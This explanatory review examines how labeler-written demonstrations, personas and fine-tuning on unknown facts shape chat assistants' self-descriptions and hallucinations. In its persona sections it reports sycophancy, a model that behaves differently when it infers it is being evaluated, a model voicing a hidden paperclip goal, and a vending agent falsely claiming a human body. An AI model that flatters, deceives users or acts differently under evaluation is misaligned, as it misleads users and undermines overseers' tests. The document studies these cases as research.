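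InstructGPT's own records avoid this problem for length, since Ouyang and colleagues measured both kinds of request in tokens. These figures combine the SFT data for training and for validation, which is the part held back for checking the model:

| | Requests labelers wrote | Requests customers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 12,845 | 1,533 |
| Average length of request | 437 tokens | 153 tokens |
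| Median length of request | 324 tokens | 67 tokens |
| Average length of reply | 38 tokens | 88 tokens |
| Median length of reply | 18 tokens | 39 tokens |

The invented requests were nearly three times as long on average, and their replies were less than half as long. Few-shot requests probably account for much of the difference, because they include several solved examples and often need only a word or two in reply. Ouyang and colleagues do not report lengths for plain requests alone, so these averages don't show that people ramble when they pretend to be users.

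Half of the replies to invented requests had 18 tokens or fewer, which is about one sentence, so the model trained on little of the longer writing that customers mostly wanted. The SFT loss adds up over tokens, so the longer replies to customers counted for more than their number suggests. Customers sent 11 percent of these requests, but the replies to them contained about 22 percent of the reply tokens, based on multiplying the counts by the average lengths.

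The labelers also marked characteristics of the requests, which allows an indirect comparison between invented requests and those from customers. They found sensitive content in 0.9 percent of the SFT training requests, most of which labelers had invented, and in 6.9 percent of the reward model's training requests, most of which came from customers. If labelers had invented no sensitive requests and 8.6 percent of customers' requests had been sensitive, the two figures would have been 1.0 and 6.9 percent. The actual figures are therefore consistent with labelers almost never inventing sensitive requests, even though OpenAI had chosen them for their skill with such material. The evidence is inconclusive because the researchers changed the labels during the project and not every request received every label.

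The difference in ambiguity was smaller, with labelers marking 5.1 percent of the SFT requests as ambiguous, compared with 7.9 percent of the others. This gap is narrower than one might expect, since labelers who invented requests could make them as clear as they liked. However, labelers were also allowed to skip the most confusing customer requests when writing demonstrations, and an incomplete few-shot example can be ambiguous too.

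### Rules that made requests tidier

Some differences between invented and real requests come from the instructions writers were given, and would exist even if the writers pretended perfectly. Kilcher and colleagues asked OpenAssistant's volunteers for questions that reflected "real-life situations and needs", with varied phrasing, politeness and amounts of context. They also told the volunteers not to leave typos or grammatical errors in a request, write one without a clear purpose, or change the subject without warning.

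Real users do all of these things, and misspellings were common even in Reilly's typed queries. A volunteer who followed the rules would correct "basil dieing, help" to something like "My basil plant is dying. How can I save it?" Labelers then checked each opening message and were to tag it "not appropriate" if it lacked a clear request.

The rules for volunteers playing the assistant, by contrast, assumed that some users would be unclear or rude. These volunteers were to ask for clarification if they could not tell what the user wanted, avoid answering an unclear request when another reading was possible, and stay polite to rude users. These are good rules, but the volunteers could practice the first two only when someone playing the user had broken the rules for users. The organizers would have collected more examples of good clarifying questions if they had accepted some of the unclear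 requests.

The conversations were also short. The settings published with the data limited each one to a depth of five, which allows the user at most two follow-up messages. That is enough for a correction or a further question, but not for an exchange in which the user tries three suggestions, reports that none worked, and then mentions the detail that explains why.

The organizers discouraged spelling mistakes because they look like carelessness or spam, and thousands of anonymous volunteers produced plenty of both. The rule against requests that could only be refused kept harmful material out of a public dataset. But a model that will receive careless, vague and sometimes alarming messages needs examples of how to answer them, and these rules removed such messages from the human-written demonstrations.

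### What people still write

People who used these datasets soon began replacing the replies while keeping the requests. *Improving Instruction Following in Language Models through Proxy-Based Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports a comparison in which ChatGPT answered Dolly's requests and GPT-4 judged its answers against the employees'. GPT-4 scored each pair in both orders. It favored ChatGPT's answer in 9,914 cases and the employee's in 1,997, with more than 3,000 ties.

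GPT-4 is not a neutral judge here, because Hugging Face warns that such judges tend to prefer models trained on GPT output, and one side of this comparison was itself a GPT model. The employees had also worked quickly from brief guidelines. Still, the researchers went on to make a version of Dolly that kept the employees' questions but replaced their answers with replies from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which people write the requests and models that anyone can download write the replies. It calls datasets built to reflect real needs "simulations" that still fall short of those needs. Logs of conversations with chatbots contain more varied requests, but their replies may be bad. Replacing the replies preserves the requests, although in a longer conversation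 the user's follow-ups still respond to the original replies.

Models can also write the requests. For the Self-Instruct dataset, a language model generated new requests and replies from a small set of human-written examples. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* keeps 81,673 requests from Self-Instruct, nearly four times the number of English requests it keeps from OpenAssistant's thousands of volunteers.

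Open datasets like these show where human writing has become less common, but not how much of it goes into the commercial assistants of 2026. A percentage would also depend on what counts as human writing. If a company pays a doctor to write example answers to medical questions, her answers are demonstrations, like the basil labeler's. If it pays her instead to write the criteria for grading a model's answers, none of her sentences become targets, and a count of human-written replies would leave out her work.

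## Can an AI truthfully say what a person playing it writes?

The contractors, employees and volunteers who wrote demonstrations for chat assistants had bodies, families and memories, and people draw on these when they write. A labeler may truthfully write "That movie made me cry," but the sentence is false coming from a model that has learned to repeat it. The basil labeler's two dead plants are a more ordinary example of the same problem.

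Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common sentences that an AI could not truthfully say are in material that developers used to train chatbots. They took about 100 exchanges, each a message and its response, from each of nine sources. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each exchange as if they had sent the message and "Robot R" had answered. They rated from 1 to 5 whether R could "truthfully say" the response and whether a person could have said it, and then how comfortable they were with the response coming from R and from a person. The survey described R to some workers as a futuristic humanoid robot and to others as a friendly chatbot from 2027.

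The researchers threw out more than half of the surveys, mostly for careless answers, and kept 355 from 286 people. This left 880 exchanges, with 4.3 ratings per question on average. They counted a response as possible if both the mean and the median of its ratings were at least 3.

| Source | Who produced the response | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | A worker playing a booking clerk | Almost none |
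| Empathetic Dialogues | A worker listening to someone's experience | About 10% |
| Persuasion For Good | A worker urging a donation to charity | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | A worker chatting with the help of an article | About 14% |
| Reddit | Users of the website | About 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat | Workers with assigned personas getting to know each other | About 30% |
| Blender | A chatbot in conversation | About a third |
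| Blender 2 | A chatbot answering messages that ask, or nearly ask, whether it is human | About a third |
| PersonaChat personas | Single sentences from the persona descriptions | About half |

One worker in Multi-Session Chat wrote about getting a job as a substitute teacher. All three raters gave this a 5 for a person and a 1 for the chatbot. Blender, which was trained on a mixture much like the human sources in the table, told a user that it had an older sister who was its best friend. It made impossible claims at least as often as the people in those sources did.

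With 100 responses per source, a share of 30 percent has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and disagreement among raters adds more uncertainty. The gap between MultiWOZ and Multi-Session Chat is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Wizard of Wikipedia and Reddit could be.

### Playing a system or playing oneself

Gros and colleagues recommend that anyone collecting Wizard-of-Oz data make clear to the wizard that she is playing a machine. The advice is sensible, but their survey did not test it. MultiWOZ's wizards played a clerk, a job a person could hold, and still wrote things a machine could truthfully say. This is because questions about hotels gave them no reason to mention their own lives, while people who are supposed to get to know each other have good reason to do so.

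The task may therefore matter more than what the writer pretends to be. A company could test this by giving labelers the same requests, telling half to answer as an AI and half as themselves, and counting the sentences in each group's answers that an AI could not truthfully say.

In PersonaChat, much of the fault lay in the instructions, because the personas that workers were told to play described human lives. A full persona has three to five sentences. If each sentence of a four-sentence persona had an even chance of being possible for a machine, independently of the others, only about 6 percent of such personas would be possible throughout, so a developer who gave a chatbot one of them would almost certainly make it lie.

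The researchers did try telling language models that they were an AI, using a prompt that introduced a helpful AI assistant, followed by 40 messages that had drawn low-rated responses in the original data. About 17 percent of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were impossible for a machine (with a 90 percent interval of 8 to 25). The experiment showed no difference between models with about 1 billion parameters and those with about 175 billion. A labeler would probably do better, since she knows that software can't have a sister. But she could still make mistakes, as the wizard behind the robot vacuum cleaner did with a rule the researchers had invented.

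The basil labeler's sentence about killing two plants is easy to rewrite as "Overwatering often kills basil, so wait until the top inch of soil is dry", which keeps the advice without claiming personal experience.

### What the raters could not settle

These ratings record what people believe about machines. In a pilot study, some participants thought a machine could not use slang, so the researchers added examples of possible and impossible responses to the instructions. In the main survey, some raters explained low scores by saying that R could not, for example, listen to a song. People over 50 and people who seldom used voice assistants tended to think less was possible for a machine.

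The ratings were also noisy. Workers who gave an exchange a 3 gave it a 3 again later in the same survey only about half the time. Gros and colleagues asked each worker to explain one set of ratings, and of the 215 explanations for scores of 3 or less, 80 gave no clear reason. They estimate that even a perfect predictor of the majority's verdict would be right only about 87 percent of the time if they repeated the survey with new raters.

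R was imaginary, which is a bigger limitation for training data. "Your table is booked" passes because a machine can book a table, but it would be false from a model that had merely copied the sentence from Facebook M's staff. The survey catches "I have an older sister" but would miss "I checked the opening hours", which is more likely to mislead someone because people are more likely to act on it. To judge the claim about opening hours, a reviewer has to know which tools the assistant has and whether it used them in this conversation.

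Some researchers object to chatbots' use of "I" as well as to their false statements. In *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023) argue that first-person pronouns may encourage users to treat the system as conscious. They give the example of a chatbot asked about the feeling of sun on the skin. It answers that "as an AI language model" it has no physical form or personal experiences, but that it understands many people enjoy the sensation. The researchers offer a version without "I", in which "the data used to develop this model" suggests that people enjoy it.

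That is a reason to be careful about the impression a reply gives, but the word "I" does not make a sentence false. "I can't see your plant" is true when said by an assistant that has no camera and hasn't been given a photo, and it would be no truer in the third person.

### Questions about the assistant itself

The labeler knows that a language model has never grown basil. It is harder for her to answer truthfully when a user asks, "Do you like helping people with their plants?" or "Does it bother you when I'm rude?" She has never been a language model and nobody can tell her the right answer, but whatever she writes becomes the target.

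*the void*, a long essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), discusses how the assistant character was invented. Developers first asked language models to continue conversations with a helpful AI assistant when no such assistant existed, so the pretraining text contained no record of one. They described the character as helpful, honest and harmless, which leaves out nearly everything a novelist would want to know about it. People writing for the character, and models predicting it, had to invent the rest. Later models also learned from what people had written about earlier chatbots, so some of these inventions became facts about what an AI assistant is like. In a reply to readers, nostalgebraist attributes most of the noticeable traits of existing assistants to choices people made early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or to models filling in details that nobody had specified.

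One reader of *the void* compares this to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You know about its planet, the climate there and how its species evolved. Then your partner asks about its favorite video games, so you make up an answer and build on it. A labeler playing an assistant before ChatGPT knew even less about the character.

Richard Ngo replies that the same is true of people. Being "Richard" does not determine what he thinks of an essay, so he starts from a few beliefs about himself, such as that he is polite and seeks the truth, and constructs an opinion that fits them. Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, similarly holds that speaking as "yourself" means speaking as a character you have chosen. This seems right about how people form a self-image, but it does not help the labeler much. Ngo can ask his friends whether he is polite, and a man who says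 he likes coffee can taste some, but a labeler who wrote that the assistant loved helping people had no assistant to check the claim against.

Chris Leong makes the more practical objection that companies leave less of a void now that they write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. A longer description gives the labeler more to work with, but the added detail doesn't by itself make the description true.

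Other readers think the essay gives reinforcement learning too little credit for the assistant's character. Much of their argument concerns sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. nostalgebraist cited studies in which models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became barely more so during it. Another reader answered that reinforcement learning probably did cause an episode of extreme sycophancy at OpenAI. Both could be right about different models. If the critics are right about recent models, the people who rated replies shaped the assistant's character along with the people who wrote them.

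### The average labeler or a character

In late 2024, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a much simpler account, describing a chatbot as "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*. He compared asking a chatbot how to run a government to paying "Mary from Ohio" ten dollars to research the question for half an hour while following the company's 100 pages of instructions. In his account, if the chatbot calls a question debated, it does so because the instructions told labelers to. On medical questions, the labeler may be a doctor.

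This explains a lot about an assistant's tone and caution, but for statements about the assistant itself, Mary's instructions matter most. If she writes "I don't have feelings", she is passing on the company's position. The sentence would be false as a report of her own experience, and she cannot observe the model's.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, propose a different account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, a labeler's reply is evidence about the character. They predict that training on a request and a reply will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way.

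One way to compare the two accounts is to look for statements that no labeler would have written. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to imagine a demonstration that taught it this. They think the model was drawing on human characters from its pretraining. Their example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining sugar cravings with phrases such as "our ancestors" and "our bodies" is weaker, because a labeler writing about sugar would naturally write "our bodies" too.

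In another of their examples, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Anthropic's training probably didn't reward that, so the goal probably came from those stories.

Karpathy's later remarks come closer to this view. In December 2025, he advised people to think of language models as simulators with no "you" behind them. A user who insists on addressing a "you", he said, gets a personality implied by the statistics of the fine-tuning data. His review of 2025 also describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as a major new stage of training, where models develop by themselves ways of reasoning that Mary did not write. The remaining difference is mostly about how much of the character comes from fine-tuning and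 how much from pretraining, which may vary with the question. The labelers' lists probably matter a good deal for ten sights in Amsterdam and probably not at all for the blazer.

If Marks and colleagues are right, training an assistant on a false sentence in a demonstration can also make its behavior worse in other ways. A character who says "I killed two plants that way" is either a human being or an AI that makes things up, and the company wants neither. They make a similar argument about system prompts, the instructions a developer gives an assistant before a conversation starts. A company that wants these kept confidential could train the assistant to deny knowing of any, or to reply that it can't disclose them. Both replies keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the denial to produce a character more willing to lie. They present this as a prediction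 and are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

### Does the model become what the text says it is?

Several experiments that Marks and colleagues review tested whether training a model on text about an assistant changes how the assistant behaves. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They included no examples of Pangolin doing so, yet the model answered in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of note to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when it was told, or could work out, that it was being evaluated.

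Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI made the assistant behave worse after later training, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. In a disagreement over *the void*, Evan Hubinger had argued that later training applies so much more pressure than pretraining that it overrides whatever the model has read about AI. In Tice's experiment, at least some of the effect of the pretraining text remained after later training.

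All three experiments concern behavior. "Pangolin responds in German" becomes true once the model learns to do it, and a labeler who writes "I'll ask where the plant stands before I suggest anything" may likewise help make her sentence true. But training can't make it true that the model has two dead basil plants. Training can make the model say that it feels something, but the model's saying so afterwards is then no evidence that it does.

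Readers of *the void* also suggested a way to test whether assistants behave inconsistently because their character is so thinly described. If so, a model trained on a single real person should be more consistent. nostalgebraist, who wrote the essay, had once trained a bot on their own blog, but doubted that it was a clean test, partly because the early versions used very weak models. Another reader proposed Abraham Lincoln, but conceded that the model would not know it was an AI. Such a model might be coherent, but almost everything it said about itself would be false.

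### Rules for the word "I"

Although these arguments are unsettled, companies already write rules about what an assistant may say about itself. An early example is the set of rules for Sparrow, a 2022 DeepMind chatbot. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, Sparrow's developers (Glaese and colleagues) used reinforcement learning to penalize replies that appeared to express "preference, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", and also tried to stop it from claiming experiences that require a body. A reply such as "That movie made me cry" would have broken both rules.

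The law also sometimes limits whether an assistant can pass as human. A 2018 California statute forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence an election. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which research chatbots and commercial voice assistants mostly failed to truthfully answer questions such as "I'm a man, what about you?" Users may follow up with "Are you sure?" or "But you sound so real", so demonstrations need to include these follow-ups too.

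Filters can help enforce such rules on existing data, although the early ones were crude. Gros and colleagues trained classifiers to find responses that a machine could not truthfully give. One of the best caught 84 percent of them on the test data, but about six in ten of the responses it flagged were fine. A company could use a filter like that to choose which demonstrations a person should reread, but it wrongly flagged too many responses to be used to delete them automatically.

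A rule also needs an exception for fiction. No Robots includes Bunny, the chatbot with a stutter, and a user might ask for a story told by a gardener who has killed two plants. Marks and colleagues compare training to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. They cite experiments in which training a model on insecure code made it broadly malicious, unless the requests had explicitly asked for insecure code. By the same reasoning, training a model on a response that claims to have killed two plants is harmless if the request asks for the gardener's story.

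OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, both describing how an assistant should behave. Marks and colleagues see the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character, which training then draws out. nostalgebraist also favors describing a full character, one that knows it is an AI and that people deliberately designed its persona. A labeler with such a document no longer has to invent the assistant's view of itself.

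Feelings are still the hardest subject to write a rule for. Sparrow's developers chose to suppress any appearance of feelings. Marks and colleagues list this as one of several options, which include training the model to use whichever emotional style users prefer and interfering as little as possible. They do not know which is best, but they warn that a model trained to deny having emotions might infer that its character has emotions and is hiding them.

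Another option on their list is a fixed reply that it is unclear whether AI systems have human-like emotions, and that the assistant was trained to give this answer. If a labeler types "I was trained to give this response", the statement is false of her but becomes true of the model once the company has trained it on that reply.

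## What does a model learn from a person who knows different things?

The rewritten advice "Overwatering often kills basil" includes no claim of personal experience, so a model can say it truthfully. It may still be wrong for the person asking if the labeler chose it because of something only she knew. For example, the ChatGPT trainer recommended more light because of a dark windowsill she never mentioned, so the model gets her recommendation without the reason for it.

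Suppose many trainers each write "Why is my basil dying?" with a particular plant in mind. Thirty percent picture a dark windowsill and recommend more light, and 70 percent picture soggy soil and recommend less water. Write *h* for the visible conversation and *u* for what the writer knows that the conversation leaves out. She writes reply *y* with probability π_w(y | h, u), but the model has only *h*. The SFT loss is smallest when the model reproduces the proportions in its data, as with the replies that started with "Water" and "Check", so the model learns

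$$\pi(y \mid h) = \sum_u p(u \mid h)\,\pi_w(y \mid h, u)$$

The model's probability of giving a reply is the probability that a writer would give it, averaged over what writers of this conversation might know and weighted by how often they know it. In this example, the model recommends more light 30 percent of the time, whatever is wrong with the user's plant. Although every trainer gave good advice about the plant she pictured, the user gets the right advice only by chance.

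Someone who saw only the question about the plant should ask where the plant stands. The trainers all know this already, so none of them writes that reply, and the best reply has zero probability in the average of their responses.

The picture-guessing game that de Vries and colleagues call an artificial task has the same structure, because the wizard who answers the player's questions can see which object is hidden. If a developer trained a model on the wizard's answers without telling it which object was hidden, the model could learn how often the answer to such a question is yes, but not whether the answer is yes in a particular game.

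### One hundred looked-up answers

The answer to a general factual question depends only on the question, unlike the answer to a question about a basil plant on someone's windowsill, so a model could in principle store it. But if the model hasn't stored the answer, it has no more access to it than to the state of the plant.

Suppose a labeler receives 100 questions about obscure towns, looks up every answer and writes each one as a plain statement. The pretrained model can already answer 60 of them, and for these SFT teaches it to state information it learned in pretraining. It has no information connecting the other 40 questions to their answers. Long training may make it memorize those 40 answers, but that won't help with a town outside the data. It can still learn to answer questions about other towns with confident statements, because all 100 examples follow that pattern.

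Users later ask about 100 other towns, and the model has again learned the answers for 60. If one in ten of its guesses about the rest is right, users get 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, all in the same tone. If the labeler had written "I don't know" for the 40 towns in her set that the model hadn't learned about, and the model had picked up the habit, users would get 60 right answers and 40 admissions of ignorance, losing four lucky guesses and avoiding 36 false statements. But the labeler couldn't tell which 40 to mark, because she was working from an encyclopedia and couldn't see what the model had learned.

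Gao (2021) made an early version of this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. (Behavior cloning means training a system to copy recorded behavior, which includes SFT.) John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a 2023 talk. The Decoder reports his example of a labeler who answers a question about the Han Solo spin-off film with its title, "Solo". If the model did not learn that title in pretraining, training on the correct answer teaches it to answer without knowing.

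Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out Schulman's argument at greater length and limits it to questions that the model must answer from what it learned in training. The argument does not apply to summarizing a text the user supplies, because the request contains everything the model needs, or to writing stories, which are meant to be invented. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning for questions the model must answer from training, because it gives made-up answers bad scores.

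Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so a model trained on "Solo" may simply learn the title. Goldberg had accepted that memorizing an answer does no harm, but argued that developers want training to carry over to other questions, and that guessing would carry over. The second objection was that, in the InstructGPT paper, the SFT models made things up less often than both the original GPT-3 and the models after RLHF. But the paper measured this on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, the kind of request that Goldberg had set aside.

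### Taking a guess for knowledge

A guess does further damage in a longer reply because the model continues from its own words. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this with a small game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the game without the expert's information learns to open each box half the time.

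The model also learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize, because this always happens in the records. The expert knows where the prize is, so the expert's choice of box reveals its location. If the model picks a box at random and treats its own choice the same way, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(*a*). A choice made without knowing θ carries no information about θ, so the original odds stay in place:

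$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When a labeler writing as a chat assistant says "The town is in Hubbard County", she has looked it up, so she can go on to name the county seat and the nearest lake. In her data, a confident first sentence reliably indicates that the writer has the facts. If a model trained on this data guesses the county, it then continues as she would, adding more details in the same tone.

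Ortega and colleagues point out that computing the effect of an intervention requires knowing the causal structure, which here includes the fact that the expert saw something before choosing. A developer who has only the finished transcripts may not know this. Ortega and colleagues also note that the problem shrinks when the model observes enough to identify the hidden variable. For example, if the labeler pastes the encyclopedia entry into the request, the model has the same information she does.

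### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Schulman and Goldberg reasoned from how training works. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta. They asked the pretrained model each trivia question 12 times and counted a question as more unfamiliar the more often the model failed. Then they fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third had the same number of "I don't know" replies, but placed them without regard to what the model knew.

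The model trained only on correct answers and the one trained with well-placed "I don't know" replies both got most of the easy new questions right. As the questions became less familiar, the first gave more wrong answers, while the second said "I don't know" more often. When those replies were placed at random in the training data, the resulting model said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it could answer the question. So a labeler's "I don't know" replies help only if they go with questions that the particular model being trained can't answer.

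Kang and colleagues explain the pattern as a "blind guess". When nothing in a question helps the model predict the answer, it minimizes its loss by predicting the mix of targets that unfamiliar questions had in training. This is the averaging formula with the looked-up answers in place of *u*. They tested this explanation on multiple-choice questions by making B the target for half of the unfamiliar examples and C the target for the other half. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

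### Do new facts damage old ones?

Copying from someone who knows more might also damage what the model already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and one of Google's PaLM 2 models. For each question, they prompted the pretrained model with ten different sets of solved examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classified a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36 percent of the facts. For example, when asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave guesses that included Louisiana and Texas, but the correct answer is Hubbard County.

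They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped at the best moment, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had barely learned them. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and it did worse on questions outside the training set. A simple equation fits the results closely:

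$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the dataset, the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and accuracy is in percent. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. For such a dataset, Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy falling from a peak of 43.0 percent to 38.8 percent at the end of training.

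When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on facts it didn't know, its accuracy on questions it had answered reliably before training was still 95.6 percent at the best stopping point, but 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. The damage also spread across topics. Training on where places are, for example, could harm answers about who founded a company. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of generating answers without a basis in what it knows.

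That interpretation now looks doubtful. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. It stayed high when the training data contained no unknown facts. They then taught a model invented facts about places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning facts about the coded places caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them.

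The model had no information about either kind of place, so if it were only learning to answer without knowledge, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts that the model represents similarly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding from the same year, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

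Kaplan and colleagues measured whether a model loses facts it had. Their results do not refute Schulman, whose argument, like Kang's experiments, is about how a model responds to questions it could never answer. A labeler who looks things up can cause both problems, and they need different remedies.

Interference has some good remedies. Updating only the model's attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, taught it the question-and-answer format while it learned just 1 percent of the unknown facts. Developers who also want the model to learn the new facts can use self-distillation, in which they save a copy of the model after a little training on facts it already knew, then add a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions drift from the copy's. This cut the fall in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts.

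The effect is smaller in ordinary training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with model-written replies, accuracy after standard SFT was 7.4 points below the best any run reached, but only 2.6 points below the model's accuracy before training.

### The price of "I don't know"

The obvious solution to the problem of the 40 towns is to include examples of abstention, and Gekhman and colleagues tested this. They took the dataset that was half unknown facts and changed the target for each unknown fact to "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model answered 55.6 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 34 right answers and 21 wrong ones, compared with 39 right and 61 wrong for the model trained on the looked-up answers. For most purposes, avoiding 40 wrong answers is worth losing about five right ones.

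A company has to test its own model to find the facts that model hasn't learned, though, and repeat the test for the next model. Long answers are also harder to handle than short ones. A reply about the history of coffee may contain 30 claims, of which the model has learned 24, and "I don't know" would be a poor substitute for the whole reply.

### Longer replies written by volunteers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, looked at longer text, starting with biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, an automatic checker that splits a text into single facts and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. A pretrained Llama 2 7B scored 39.1 on its own and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved documents. But fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model, which scored 35.7, compared with 37.9 for one fine-tuned on the biographies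 written without documents.

Next they fine-tuned the much larger Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant requests. They compared the volunteers' replies with replies the pretrained model wrote itself after seeing a few of the volunteers' as examples. They also tried a mixture that kept the volunteers' replies except where a request called for facts. The biography results were:

| Replies used for SFT | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
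|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model shown examples) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Volunteers' | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The model's own | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| Mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The model trained on volunteers' replies wrote more, and it got more facts right and more wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from length, since the facts a model adds to a longer biography tend to be ones it has lower confidence in. On a separate set of 141 requests for knowledge, this model scored slightly higher than either alternative (54.4 against 53.3 and 54.2), so the advantage of training on the model's own replies did not hold on every test. On general requests, a judge model preferred the answers of the model trained on the mixture to those of the model trained on volunteers' replies only 51.2 percent of the time.

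Lin and colleagues inferred that the volunteers' replies contained facts the model didn't know, without checking the facts one by one. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked them in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant. For each factual claim in a volunteer's reply, a second model wrote five questions, and the pretrained model, Qwen3 4B, answered each one twice. They counted the claim as known if at least two of the questions drew a matching answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. By this test, the model knew 79.4 percent of the claims. The invented labeler with her 100 obscure towns was an extreme case, but this small model still didn't know about one in five of the real volunteers' factual claims.

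Becker and colleagues then had a model rewrite the replies without the unknown claims and used the result for SFT. They asked a model trained on the original replies and one trained on the rewritten replies for biographies of 500 people. The first declined to write only four, and 36.0 percent of its claims were correct. The second declined 252, and 56.2 percent of its claims were correct. These figures imply that wrong claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while correct ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

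Most of the refusals were for people about whom the other model had made things up. A milder filter, which removed only claims the pretrained model gave a low probability, raised the correct share to 45.1 percent with almost no loss of correct claims and just three refusals. Training on the model's own replies, as Lin and colleagues had done, did not help here (34.0 percent). A 4-billion-parameter model gets many facts wrong, and training on its own text reinforces those mistakes.

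### Does reinforcement learning fix it?

Goldberg's remedy was to score the model's own answers. Kang and colleagues found that it works if the scores are right. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is then worth

$$0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$$

points on average. When "I don't know" also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it cost nothing, the model learned to abstain. With those scores, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 60 percent, and the developer never has to find out in advance which facts the model knows.

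In RLHF, however, the scores usually come from a reward model, which has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies by GPT-3.5, which included accurate details that the reward model couldn't check, so it learned to give unfamiliar details high scores. They trained another on biographies by the pretrained model it was built from. The unfamiliar details in those were mostly false, so it learned to give such details lower scores. After SFT alone, 47 percent of the claims in the trained model's biographies were true. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model raised this to 53 percent, and with the second to 64 percent.

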